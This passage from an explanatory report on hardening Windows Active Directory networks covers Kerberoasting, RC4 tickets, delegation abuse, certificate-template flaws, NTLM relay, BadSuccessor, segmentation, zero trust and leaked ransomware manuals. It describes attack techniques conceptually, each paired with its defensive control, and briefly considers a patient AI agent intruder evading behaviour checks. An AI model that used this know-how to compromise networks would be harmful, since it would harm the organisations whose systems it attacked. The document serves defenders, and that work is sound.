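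Specialists disagree about where Tier 0 ends. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) criticises Microsoft's definition for starting with "direct control" and then adding indirect control without explaining the difference. According to the article for Quest, most directories have too many Tier 0 accounts, and their administrators don't know about many of them.

*When the shield becomes the sword* (Gudekli, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft's incident response team in which an intruder went from a help-desk workstation to control of the whole domain in less than four hours, without using an unknown software flaw. The intruder went through the company's privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and opens sessions for them. The company had bought the server to improve security.

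Gudekli often sees companies put this server in Tier 1, although it manages Tier 0. A Tier 1 administrator then controls it, and an intruder with that administrator's account can wait for a domain administrator to open a session. If the software changes domain administrators' passwords automatically, it needs a service account with about as much power as theirs, and the intruder can steal that account's credentials from the server without waiting for a session.

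Vendors harden these servers, sometimes with Credential Guard, but a Tier 1 administrator can turn off the protections with ordinary management tools. Gudekli proposes putting the password store in Tier 0 and giving each tier its own server for opening sessions.

Dedicated workstations can fail in the same way. *(In)tuned to Takeovers* (Van Geluwe de Berlaere, Madden and de Jong, 2024) describes a red-team exercise that the security company Mandiant ran against a client that had followed Microsoft's advice closely. The client had a tiered directory. Its cloud administrators had separate accounts, and their dedicated workstations did not belong to the local directory.

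The red team took over an application's account that could change the scripts a device-management tool ran on those workstations. When a workstation restarted, it ran the team's program. The team then waited for an administrator to activate their elevated privileges and took over the session, which gave it the highest role in the company's cloud directory. An attacker who controls the management tool can therefore compromise the workstations it manages. Van Geluwe de Berlaere and colleagues recommend requiring a second administrator to approve changes in the tool, so that one stolen account isn't enough to make them.

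The logon restrictions could have worked as intended in both cases. They stop people from using powerful accounts on weak machines, but they don't reveal that a supposedly ordinary server controls the domain. Finding such servers requires mapping who controls what, which intruders can also do.

### Adoption and cost

Microsoft (2022) reported that, of the customers it had helped to recover from attacks over the previous year, 98% had no tiers in their directory and none used privileged access workstations. These figures suggest that few companies had adopted the controls, but they are weak evidence that the controls work, because they cover only victims and not similar companies that escaped. If 98% of all companies lacked tiers and tiers made no difference, about 98% of victims would lack them too.

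Australian government figures cover organisations whether or not they had been attacked. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) found that 22% of government bodies had reached the second maturity level in all eight of its recommended strategies, one of which is restricting administrator privileges. The figure was 15% in 2024, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, although the level had been mandatory for many of these bodies since July 2022. Some bodies that fell short may have restricted administrator privileges properly but failed at another strategy, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many use tiers.

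Most of the expense is labour. Devore estimated that designing and deploying the workstations could take hundreds of hours. The company must then maintain them separately, because the staff and tools that support ordinary laptops would otherwise control Tier 0. In a small company, that may mean installing updates by hand.

Administrators also have to carry two laptops or work through a virtual machine, and switch accounts for different tasks. Devore, a Microsoft engineer, says that IT staff know the best practices and still take shortcuts. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* warns that overly strict rules drive people to work around them. None of these sources measures how often that happens.

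### Protecting only the top tier

Because of these costs, many companies start with Tier 0, as Microsoft advises. It has the fewest administrators, and an attacker who controls it can control everything else. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions takes a similar approach. Its *Privileged Users Security Policy* sorts privileged roles into four tiers and requires dedicated workstations only for the riskier work in the top two, so support staff who reset passwords don't need one.

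Protecting only Tier 0 is not enough, because most intruders want what is in Tier 1, such as payroll records and customer databases. A criminal who encrypts the main servers there can demand a ransom without touching a domain controller. If the furniture maker had protected only Tier 0, the intruder could still have used the technician's old rights to take over the file server.

In Dunagan and colleagues' map of a large network, most footholds still led to large numbers of other machines when each powerful account was confined to a single machine and nothing else changed. That rule differs from tiering, but the result is another reason for caution because it shows how much access can remain after a company restricts its most powerful accounts.

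Starting with Tier 0 still makes sense for a company that can't do everything at once, as long as it protects the whole tier. If it buys secure workstations for its five domain administrators but lets 20 people manage the hypervisor from ordinary laptops, an attacker can still reach the domain controllers through any of those laptops. The company would do better to move the hypervisor and the backups into Tier 0 before spending anything on Tier 1.

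## Securing Kerberos and the Windows certificate service

Even when administrators have separate accounts and workstations, an intruder with an ordinary employee's account may be able to take on someone else's identity. Any employee's account can request Kerberos tickets, and in many companies it can request certificates too. Whether an intruder can use these to impersonate someone depends on how the company sets up its service accounts, delegation rights and certificate service.

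### How Kerberos issues tickets

Kerberos protects its tickets with keys that Windows derives from passwords. Suppose the clerk opens the company's accounting database:

1. At logon, the clerk's computer encrypts the current time with a key derived from the clerk's password. The domain controller, which has the same key, checks the result and returns a ticket-granting ticket.
2. The computer exchanges this ticket for a service ticket to the database. The domain controller encrypts the service ticket with a key derived from the password of the service account, the account that runs the database.
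3. The database server decrypts the service ticket, which lists the clerk's identity and groups, and uses the list to determine what the clerk may open.

In step 2 the domain controller doesn't check whether the clerk has any reason to use the database, because the database server decides who gets access. Any user can therefore collect tickets to every service in the domain.

### Guessable passwords on service accounts

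In an attack called Kerberoasting, an intruder collects service tickets and copies them to another computer. A program there guesses passwords, deriving a key from each and trying to decrypt the ticket with it, until one works. The company sees no failed logons or account lockouts. The attack exploits the assumption that only the service and the domain controller can know the password. According to Microsoft (2024), Kerberoasting is becoming more effective because graphics processors speed up the guessing.

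Services that run under a computer's own account resist the attack because Windows gives that account a long random password. The exposed accounts are those that someone created by hand with a password a person could remember.

An intruder who can test a billion passwords a second will find a service account's password within ten seconds if it is among the ten billion most common. A random eight-character password drawn from the 95 characters on an English keyboard could take up to 77 days to find, and a random 14-character one could take more than 100 billion years.

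The best control is therefore a managed service account, for which Windows generates a random 120-character password. Some programs and non-Windows systems can't use these accounts. For them, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a password of at least 30 unpredictable characters, while Microsoft's minimum is 14. Even 14 random characters would take too long to crack at the speed above, so the extra length matters mainly when a person makes up the password.

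The agencies also advise keeping service accounts out of powerful groups. If the account that runs a database belongs to Domain Admins, an intruder who guesses its password controls the whole domain.

Kerberoasting is hard to detect because employees' computers request service tickets all day. A burst of requests from one user for many services is suspicious, but an intruder can spread the requests over weeks. A decoy service account can catch even a slow intruder who requests a ticket for it.

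A related weakness affects accounts that a company has exempted from the check in step 1, usually to support old software. Anyone who can reach the domain controller can obtain material for guessing these accounts' passwords, even without an account of their own. Requiring the check for every account prevents this.

### Old encryption

Guessing is much faster if the ticket uses RC4, a cipher from the 1980s. Microsoft explains that Windows uses the account's NTLM hash as the RC4 key. This is the same unsalted hash that makes pass-the-hash possible, and it is very quick to calculate. The newer cipher, AES, adds a salt and repeats the calculation thousands of times for each guess. If AES makes guessing 1,000 times slower, the random eight-character password takes up to 210 years to guess, but the common one still takes less than three hours.

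Every version of Windows since Server 2008 can use AES, as Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) points out. Domain controllers nevertheless kept RC4 enabled by default, so an intruder could ask for the weaker ticket. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) describes how the company ended this in three steps:

- The updates of January 13, 2026 added warnings about services that still depended on RC4.
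- From April 14, updated domain controllers assumed that an account with no encryption setting of its own supports only AES. Administrators could still reverse the change.
- The July updates removed that option.

Accounts explicitly set to accept RC4 still accept it, and administrators can still allow RC4 as the default for the domain, which leaves all its accounts exposed. A company with one old storage device that can't handle AES would do better to allow RC4 only for that device's account and give the account a long random password, which is impractical to guess even with RC4. Some old accounts have no AES keys yet, and resetting their passwords creates them.

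### Delegation

When an employee requests a document through the furniture maker's intranet, the web server has to fetch it from the file server with the employee's permissions, so that nobody sees documents they shouldn't. Kerberos allows this through delegation.

In the oldest form, unconstrained delegation, the employee's computer sends the web server a copy of the employee's ticket-granting ticket. The web server can then act as the employee anywhere in the domain, and so can an intruder who controls it. The intruder may not have to wait for a privileged user to connect, because some Windows features let one machine make another connect to it. If the machine that connects is a domain controller, the intruder can use its ticket to take over the domain.

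With constrained delegation, the directory lists the services on which the web server may act for users. If the list contains only the file server's shared folders, an intruder on the web server can impersonate employees only there. The company can also exclude its administrators' accounts from delegation, either by marking them as unavailable for it or by adding them to the Protected Users group.

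In a newer variant, the target's own directory object lists the accounts that may impersonate users to it. Anyone who can edit that object can add an account to the list, so a company mapping its attack paths needs to include this permission.

### How a certificate serves as a logon

A certificate is a signed electronic document that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Whoever holds the matching private key can prove they are the person or machine named. Many companies issue certificates for Wi-Fi, smart cards and internal websites through Active Directory Certificate Services, an optional part of Windows Server. The server that signs them is the certificate authority.

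If a certificate is valid for logon, its holder can present it to the domain controller instead of a password and receive a ticket-granting ticket. An intruder on the clerk's laptop may be able to request such a certificate in the clerk's name without administrator rights and without accessing LSASS memory. The certificate keeps working after the clerk changes the password, often for years. A company that responds to an intrusion by resetting passwords must also find and invalidate the affected accounts' certificates.

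Each certificate follows a template, which sets who may request it, what it can be used for and where the name in it comes from. Website templates reasonably let the requester supply the name, because one server may host several addresses. A template is dangerous if it lets any employee supply the name and also makes the certificate valid for logon. An employee can then request a certificate in a domain administrator's name, and the certificate authority signs it. The domain controller accepts the certificate because it trusts the authority's signature, although nobody checked the name.

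### The flaws in *Certified Pre-Owned*

Schroeder and Christensen (2021), in *Certified Pre-Owned*, were the first to examine these dangers at length. The two SpecterOps researchers described eight classes of flaw and found nearly every certificate service they checked vulnerable. The eight come down to five kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | What an intruder gains | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A logon template lets requesters choose the name | A certificate in an administrator's name | Take names from the directory, or require a manager's approval |
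| A template issues certificates for any purpose, or for making requests on others' behalf | A certificate with unintended uses, or one for another user | Limit the purposes and who may request for whom |
| Too many accounts can edit templates or the authority's settings | The power to create one of the other flaws | Reserve these permissions for Tier 0 |
| A setting on the authority lets any request include an extra name | The first flaw, in templates that were otherwise safe | Turn the setting off |
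| The authority's web pages accept forwarded logons | A certificate for whoever's logon the intruder forwarded | Remove the pages, or tie each logon to its connection |

Some of these mistakes are easy to overlook. Schroeder and Christensen found that several companies had a certificate template that every computer in the domain could edit, so an intruder who controlled any one of those computers could make the template dangerous.

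The certificate authority belongs in Tier 0 because an intruder who steals its private key can forge certificates for anyone in the domain, by default for up to five years. The authority has no record of issuing the forged certificates, so the company can't revoke them individually and will probably have to rebuild the whole certificate service.

Some of the servers around the certificate authority also need securing. Microsoft recommended that one type of web server, used for certificate requests, have constrained delegation rights to the authority. Schroeder and Christensen (2022), in *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!*, point out that an intruder who takes over that server's service account can use those rights to get into the authority.

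### Strong certificate mapping

Domain controllers used to match a certificate to an account mainly by the name in it. In 2022 the researcher Oliver Lyak found a way to exploit these names to take over a domain, and Microsoft responded with strong certificate mapping. Microsoft's *KB5014754* explains that the certificate authority now adds the requester's security identifier to the certificate. This number is unique to one account, and Windows never reuses it. The domain controller compares it with the account's own identifier and rejects the logon if they differ. Companies can also link a certificate to an account by hand, for example by its serial number.

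Microsoft released the change on May 10, 2022, but at first domain controllers mostly logged a warning when a certificate had no such link. Microsoft planned to enforce the rule in 2023, then postponed enforcement to February 11, 2025. Administrators could still return to the lenient mode until the updates of September 9, 2025.

Strong mapping closes the fourth flaw in the table. If the clerk adds an administrator's name to a request, the authority still inserts the clerk's number, and the domain controller detects the mismatch. Strong mapping doesn't close the first flaw, because a template that lets the requester supply the name can also let the requester supply the number, and any user can look up an administrator's number in the directory. Forwarded logons also get past the check, because the authority issues the certificate to the account whose logon it received and inserts that account's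 number. Google therefore still recommends that companies stop requesters from choosing names or have a manager approve each request.

New flaws have kept appearing. By August 2025, SpecterOps' *Certify 2.0* (2025) counted eight more techniques since the original study. In July 2026, Microsoft fixed another flaw, Certighost. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-54121* advisory, an ordinary user could change details of a machine account and obtain a certificate to log on as that machine, possibly a domain controller. Working exploit code was public by the end of the month, although Expert Insights' *Microsoft Urges Immediate Patching of Certighost AD CS Flaw* (2026) reported that Microsoft had seen only researchers testing it. Because Certighost was a software flaw, even companies that had carefully reviewed their templates needed the update.

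### Relaying, signing and channel binding

In a relay attack, an intruder forwards a victim's logon to another server as the logon happens. The intruder first gets the victim's computer to log on to a machine the intruder controls. That machine passes the target server's NTLM challenge to the victim's computer and sends the response back to the server, which then treats the intruder's connection as the victim's. The intruder never learns the password or its hash, so neither a long password nor Credential Guard prevents the attack.

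The victim can be a machine. Schroeder and Christensen showed that intruders could make a computer connect to their own machine by asking its print service to send notifications. If the computer was a domain controller, the intruders could forward its logon to the certificate authority's web pages and receive a certificate in the domain controller's name. When Schroeder and Christensen reported this in 2021, Microsoft replied that the problem didn't warrant a security update, because administrators could turn on a protection themselves.

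Signing stops many relay attacks. The client signs every message with a key that depends on the client's secret. SpecterOps explains that an intruder can forward the logon but can't sign the next message, so a server that requires signatures rejects that message. However, a directory server accepts an encrypted connection in place of signatures. Microsoft describes how an intruder can open a new encrypted connection to the server and forward the logon through it.

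Channel binding prevents an intruder from relaying a victim's logon to the server. The client and the server each calculate a token from the messages that set up their encrypted connection, and the client includes its token in the logon. In a relay, the victim connects to the intruder, who connects separately to the server, so the tokens don't match. The intruder can't replace the victim's token without the victim's secret.

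Signing and channel binding are both barriers, since patience and computing power don't help an intruder forge a signature or a token. But they protect only the servers that require them. Microsoft's *Mitigating NTLM Relay Attacks by Default* (2024) announced that Windows Server 2025 turns on channel binding for the certificate service and the directory. The default setting still admits old clients that don't support it, but companies without such clients can choose a stricter setting. TrustedSec's *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing* agrees with Microsoft that new domain controllers require signing but says that the directory's default for channel binding has not changed, so administrators should check their own servers. The AI Security Institute's hardened test network also uses signed traffic.

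### BadSuccessor

Windows Server 2025 also introduced a new kind of managed service account, partly to counter Kerberoasting. A company can use it to replace an old service account that has a weak password. The new account inherits the old one's permissions so that the service can keep running without interruption.

The domain controller identified the old account from a link stored on the new one. *BadSuccessor* (Gordon, 2025) found that the domain controller didn't check whether the new account had actually replaced the old one. An intruder who controlled a new-style account could link it to a domain administrator's account, and the new account's next ticket would include all the administrator's groups. The domain controller also gave the intruder the administrator's Kerberos keys. The intruder needed no permission over the administrator's account, and putting that account in Protected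 Users didn't prevent the attack.

An intruder who had permission to create objects in any one of the directory's organizational units, the folders in which companies sort their accounts, could create the necessary service account. Gordon found that people who weren't domain administrators had this permission in 91% of the networks examined. A single domain controller running Windows Server 2025 made the attack possible, even if the company never used the new accounts. SpecterOps' *Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor* (2025) adds that the domain must already have generated the root key for managed accounts.

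A company could tier its administrators, repair its certificate templates and give every service account a random password, and still open a new attack path by installing its first Windows Server 2025 domain controller. If a support technician could create accounts in a folder for temporary staff, that permission would do little harm before the installation but could lead to control of the whole domain afterwards. A map of attack paths drawn the day before would not show this route.

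Microsoft confirmed the flaw but rated it moderate and said it did not need an immediate fix, because an intruder must already have certain permissions to exploit it. Gordon disagreed, because companies considered those permissions harmless and no common tool flagged them as critical. Gordon published the finding on May 21, 2025, and Microsoft released a fix in August. For the almost three months in between, companies had to rely on finding and removing the permissions themselves.

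Since the fix, the domain controller issues a ticket only if the two accounts link to each other, so an intruder must also control the administrator's account object. Gordon (2025), in *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, warns that intruders who already have that control can still use the technique to extract keys, perhaps with less risk of detection than with older methods. Gordon still considers the new accounts a strong addition to the directory's security, and recommends that only Tier 0 administrators be able to create them or change their links.

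## Dividing the network and checking every connection

Tiered accounts, protected credentials and strict certificate settings limit whose identity an intruder can use, while segmentation limits which machines the intruder can connect to. A stolen ticket for the file server is useless on a laptop that can't open a connection to it. Segmentation also helps against software flaws, including undiscovered ones, because an intruder can't exploit a program without sending it data.

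### Subnets and firewalls

The traditional method divides the network into subnets, each with its own range of addresses, and puts firewalls between them. The furniture maker could have one subnet for laptops, one for servers and one for the computers that run its saws. A firewall rule might let laptops connect to the servers but not to the saw computers.

Such a firewall filters only the traffic that passes through it. Two laptops on the same subnet can usually connect to each other directly, so the firewall doesn't stop an intruder from moving between them. Servers often have the same problem. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One* (2025), a guide from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes a traditional data centre with all its servers in one segment, so any compromised laptop may be able to reach every server.

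Microsegmentation makes the segments much smaller, sometimes as small as one machine, and lets each server communicate only with the machines it needs. A company can enforce the rules with network devices, the software that runs its virtual machines, or a firewall on each machine. A firewall on a laptop keeps working when an employee takes the laptop home, but CISA notes that this kind of software may not run on factory equipment or old systems. Those still need a network device in front of them.

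### Blocking traffic between workstations

Employees' computers rarely need to accept connections from one another, because shared documents and email are on servers. *Disable Workstation-to-Workstation Communication*, a control listed by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, recommends blocking all such connections.

*Beyond the Edge* (Pyle, 2020) explains how companies can divide their networks using the firewall already included in Windows. The article focuses on SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, which also carries commands from many management tools. A newly installed copy of Windows refuses incoming SMB connections but starts accepting them when someone shares a folder. Pyle, then at Microsoft, advises companies to find out which machines need to share files, try new firewall rules on the IT department's computers, and then extend them in stages.

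Most of the effort goes into finding which connections must stay allowed. Support staff may need to connect to the laptops they repair, and CISA's *Enable Port Filtering on Host-based Firewalls* warns that blocking everything by default can break legitimate functions.

Pyle also recommends blocking outgoing SMB connections except to approved servers. Otherwise, a link in a phishing email can make a laptop try to open a folder on the intruder's machine and send that machine an NTLM logon, which the intruder may be able to relay. However, an intruder with administrator rights on the clerk's laptop can turn off its firewall, including the outgoing rules. The incoming rules on the other laptops still work, because the intruder doesn't control those machines yet.

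Pyle says the aim is to make the network "so irritating to an attacker that they just lose interest". That part of the benefit may disappear against an AI agent, which won't lose interest. But a laptop that refuses every connection from its neighbours blocks that route no matter how many times the agent tries.

### What remains of 999,000 connections

If 1,000 machines can all reach one another, there are 999,000 directed connections, the same as the number of arrows in the shared administrator password example. Suppose 980 are workstations and 20 are servers. The table shows how many connections remain under increasingly strict rules.

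| Rule | Workstation to workstation | Workstation to server | Server to workstation | Server to server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 959,420 | 19,600 | 19,600 | 380 | 999,000 |
| Workstations may reach only the servers | 0 | 19,600 | 19,600 | 380 | 39,580 |
| Servers also may not connect to workstations | 0 | 19,600 | 0 | 380 | 19,980 |
| Each workstation may also reach only five servers | 0 | 4,900 | 0 | 380 | 5,280 |

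Blocking traffic between workstations removes 96% of the connections, but an intruder on any workstation can still reach every other machine in two steps by first taking over a server. Also stopping servers from opening connections to workstations closes that route, although an intruder on the file server could still plant an infected document for employees to open.

Even under the strictest rule in the table, an intruder who takes over one server can try the other 19. Removing more of the 380 connections between servers is slower, because somebody has to find out which servers depend on which. It also matters more than you would expect from the number, since the servers hold most of what intruders want.

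### Zero trust

If a firewall rule lets laptops connect to the accounting database, it admits all of them at any hour, including one that an intruder has taken over. In a zero trust design, the company checks the user, device and purpose of every request, even when the request comes from inside the network.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, compares the older approach to an airport. Passengers pass one security check and then mix freely in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to each resource.

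The design has two main parts. A policy enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of a database, opens and closes connections. A policy decision point decides whether to allow them. When the clerk requests the accounting database, the enforcement point forwards the request, and the decision point applies the company's rules. These can depend on the clerk's role, whether the laptop is managed by the company and up to date, the time and place, and the clerk's usual behaviour. If the decision point approves, the enforcement point opens a connection to that database only. The personnel database requires a separate decision. The system can also end a session if the laptop or the clerk's behaviour starts to look suspicious.

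An intruder who steals the clerk's password and tries it from another computer should therefore fail, but one working through the clerk's own laptop may pass both the user and the device checks. NIST acknowledges that someone with a personnel officer's credentials and computer may still be able to read the employee database. Its claim that zero trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally" is too strong, because if the clerk may use the accounting server and the server's software has a flaw, the intruder may be able to take it over. Checks on behaviour might catch unusual requests, but a patient agent could keep to the clerk's working hours and habits.

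### Google's BeyondCorp

Google's BeyondCorp was an early large deployment of this design. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the project to Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack. Google moved employees' computers to an office network that offers little more than internet access, and put its internal applications on the internet behind an access proxy, a gateway that handles every request.

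Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, describe what happens when an engineer opens an application for reviewing code:

1. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as one Google manages.
2. The proxy redirects the engineer to a logon page, which asks for a password and a second factor and issues a short-lived token.
3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. Missing updates can lower a laptop's level.
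4. If all the checks succeed, the proxy passes the request to the application. It repeats the checks for every request.

An intruder on a laptop can't connect directly to the application's server, because the office network has no open route to it.

Google installed a program on employees' computers that recorded which traffic the new network would block, so that the move wouldn't interrupt their work. Google started blocking that traffic only on machines where the new network would have allowed more than 99.99% of connections over 30 days. Programs that communicated with servers using their own protocols instead of web protocols were hard to move. Ward and Beyer report that large groups of employees moved without losing productivity, but they give no evidence of how well the design worked against intruders.

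### Zero trust in practice

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. The products often didn't work together well. A system may have several decision points that don't share information, so one may record that a laptop breaks the rules while another records that its user is behaving suspiciously. Two of the early systems checked the identity and health of the laptop that made a request, but not of the machine that held the data.

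The move is also slow. CISA advises companies to start with one application, find everything it depends on, and run the new rules in a mode that only reports violations before enforcing them. Small segments restrict an intruder more than large ones, but they take more work to maintain, and each new application may need new rules. The US National Security Agency's latest guide for defence organisations, the *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), arranges 152 activities into five phases. A company that says it uses zero trust may therefore have protected a few applications and left the rest of its network open.

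### Multi-factor authentication inside the network

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code from a phone. Codes offer limited protection against phishing, because an employee may type one into a fake logon page and the intruder can pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as security keys and passkeys, prevent this. The employee has no code to type or read out, and the device instead signs a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

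Inside a Windows network, a second factor such as a smart card usually protects only the initial logon, if anything. Neither Kerberos nor NTLM lets a file server prompt the user to touch a security key, so an intruder who uses a stolen hash or ticket never encounters the second factor. Many connections to servers also come from backups and other scheduled tasks, with nobody present to respond to a prompt. Cloud services can require a second factor more easily because employees sign in to them through a web page.

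CISA's *Disable Server Message Block (SMB) Protocol* recommends multi-factor authentication for accounts that can open administrative shares, the hidden folders through which administrators reach a machine's disks. In practice, a company has to require the check before the connection opens. It can have administrators authenticate at a gateway and set servers to accept management connections only from that gateway. Some segmentation products instead keep a server's management port closed until the administrator approves a request on a phone. Both arrangements depend on segmentation, because an intruder who finds another route to the server avoids the check.

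### Evidence from intrusions

A well-known failure of segmentation is the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) recounts the case from public reports. Some stores had given a heating and ventilation contractor access to the company network to monitor temperatures and energy use. Criminals stole the contractor's credentials, got into the network and installed malware on the payment terminals.

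The NSA concludes that separating the contractor's part of the network from the payment systems could have prevented the theft, and that isolating the terminals from one another might have limited it. This is plausible, since a contractor who monitors temperatures does not need to reach a payment terminal. But the NSA made this judgement after the theft, and the criminals might have found a permitted connection through some other system.

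Cases in which segmentation stopped an intruder are harder to find, because a company may never notice an intruder whom a firewall confines to one laptop, and has little reason to publish the incident if it does. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on models. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, calculated that microsegmentation improved their measures of a network's exposure and robustness by 60% to 90%. They also wrote that the literature contained almost no assessments of its impact. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modeled an intruder who could compromise more than half of the machines on an unprotected network, and far fewer after a combination of segmentation and hardening. Like Dunagan and colleagues' results, these figures come from maps of networks rather than attacks on them.

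Studies of real outcomes support other controls more strongly than segmentation. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed empirical studies of security measures and found that managing the attack surface, which includes removing unnecessary exposure to the internet, was consistently the most effective, followed by fast patching. Segmentation may still be effective, but researchers have much less data on it because outsiders can scan a company's internet-facing systems but can't see its internal firewall rules.

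Much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. One of Basta's co-authors worked at ditno, a network security company, and both Woods and Seymour had positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer, though an insurer benefits from knowing which controls reduce its claims. Marketing surveys are much weaker evidence. TechIntelPro's *Zero Networks Powers CISA's Zero Trust Microsegmentation*, which promotes a vendor's product, cites a survey in which 96% of 145 IT professionals considered microsegmentation critical, but the survey measured their opinions, not whether microsegmentation had stopped any attackers.

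### The paths that remain

Every segment needs access to the identity systems. Laptops have to reach a domain controller to log on and obtain tickets, so a firewall can't simply block that access. An intruder on the clerk's laptop can still request tickets for Kerberoasting, even for services that the laptop can't connect to. Segmentation also offers little protection against a dangerous certificate template if ordinary employees must be able to reach the certificate authority.

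Management systems need wide access too. The server that installs updates may have to connect to all 1,000 machines, so an attacker who controls it could reach all of them. A reader of Pyle's article pointed out that one Microsoft management tool can use administrative shares to install its software on employees' computers, so a company that uses it this way can't simply turn off file sharing.

Management traffic is also hard to separate from ordinary traffic. Employees' documents and many of administrators' commands travel over SMB, so a simple rule that lets the clerk fetch an invoice from the file server may also let the intruder use the technician's credentials to send that server commands. The NSA's *Segment Networks and Deploy* (2019) recommends firewalls that identify the application, and sometimes the user's action, instead of relying on port numbers. On servers that don't share files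 with employees, administrators can set the Windows firewall to accept SMB connections only from named computers that prove their identity with Kerberos.

The devices that enforce segmentation can have flaws. In April 2024, Palo Alto Networks disclosed that intruders were exploiting a flaw in some of its firewalls that let them run commands with full control of the device. Configuration mistakes can also open a gap, as a misconfigured router did in the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. CISA advises companies to work out how an intruder could get around each form of segmentation, and to monitor any route they can't block.

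Central control gives attackers another target. The NSA warns that the controller of a software-defined network, which sets the rules for many devices, can become a priority for attackers. In a zero-trust network, an intruder who takes over the decision point can approve their own requests, and one who disables it can stop employees from working. NIST recommends logging and auditing every change to the decision point's configuration. If it controls access to the domain controllers, it belongs in Tier 0.

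## What leaked ransomware manuals rely on, and how often networks supply it

Most of the evidence for segmentation and cutting attack paths comes from maps and models of networks, which can't show whether criminals use the routes that hardening closes. Three leaks from ransomware groups provide some evidence about this. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a company's files so criminals can demand money for the key. The groups usually have to spread through the network first, because locking one laptop earns little. The leaked training manuals and private messages record what the groups looked for once inside.

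### How the files became public

Conti ranked among the top three ransomware groups by victims and ransoms in 2020 and 2021. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes how such groups divide the work. Salaried staff write the malware and run the payment sites. Affiliates break into companies and move through their networks in return for a share of the ransom.

Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* dates the first leak to August 5, 2021, when a former affiliate posted Conti's training material on XSS, a Russian-language crime forum. The archive held 37 text files, according to The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021). Cisco's threat research group, Talos, had native speakers translate all of them because machine translation had garbled some passages. The leaker, m1Geelka, first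 complained that Conti hadn't paid them, but later denied wanting revenge and said they had released only the parts that antivirus software could detect. If that is true, the files leave out some of Conti's methods that are harder to detect.

The second leak followed Conti's declaration of support for the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On February 27, 2022, a Twitter account called ContiLeaks, apparently run by a Ukrainian researcher, began publishing the group's internal chats. Gray and colleagues counted 168,624 messages from one chat server and 88,110 from another, covering June 2020 to February 2022. They had good reason to think the chats were genuine, because gaps in the logs match periods when law enforcement disrupted the group, and the Bitcoin addresses fit those researchers had already linked to Conti.

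Several security companies also studied the chats. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) traced how attackers from separate projects came together as Conti. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* mapped the group's departments, including a personnel office that searched Russian job sites for recruits. Forescout's *Analysis of Conti Leaks*, by Russian-speaking researchers, found that the attackers focused on remote desktop, domain controllers and internet-connected devices.

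Chats from Black Basta, a group that included former Conti associates, were leaked in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* reports that someone called ExploitWhispers released them on February 11, but that they attracted little notice until the security firm Prodaft described them on February 20. The leaker accused the group of attacking Russian banks, which analysts interviewed by Communications of the ACM couldn't confirm. *Black Basta exposed* (2025) reports that the leak contains 197,000 messages from 80 chat rooms.

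### What the operators depended on

The Record noted that ransomware gangs had used the Conti manual's techniques for years, and Talos found that much of the manual came from public sources, including a Russian guide to attacking Active Directory. Talos concluded that someone with relatively little experience could use it to compromise a large company's network.

That would work only if the network supplied the right conditions. The table lists five of them with the controls that remove them.

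| What the operators looked for | Evidence in the Conti manual | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable or reused passwords | Guides to guessing passwords for Windows file sharing, routers, storage devices and cameras | LAPS for local administrator accounts, and a strong, unique password for every other account and device |
| Administrators' sessions on ordinary machines | Advice on finding out who has administrator rights and obtaining their access | Tiered accounts and dedicated workstations |
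| Service accounts with weak passwords | A guide to Kerberoasting | Managed service accounts |
| Unpatched servers | A guide to using Zerologon, a flaw in domain controllers | Prompt updates |
| Backups within reach | A guide to deleting the copies Windows keeps for restoring files | Further copies kept offline, or under accounts outside the domain |

Conti's operators put a lot of work into finding administrators, searching the directory and looking up employees on LinkedIn. According to the manual, administrators are particularly easy to find in American and European companies, which often describe people's roles in the directory's comment fields. A list of administrators is most useful if they log on to machines that the intruder can reach. In at least one Conti attack, Talos's incident responders concluded that the intruders potentially had access to every account in the directory.

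The software flaws in the manual varied in age. CISA (2021), in an advisory with the FBI and the NSA, named three that Conti's operators used to gain privileges or move between machines. One was a group of flaws in an old version of Windows file sharing that dated from 2017, so victims had had about four years to install the updates. Zerologon dated from 2020, and PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows print service, became public in summer 2021. The flaws that came up in Black Basta's chats varied similarly. Health-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025), a bulletin from the health sector's information-sharing body, lists flaws ranging from one in Microsoft Office numbered in 2017 to two in Outlook numbered in 2024. Many were in email systems and would have helped the group get into a company more than move around in it.

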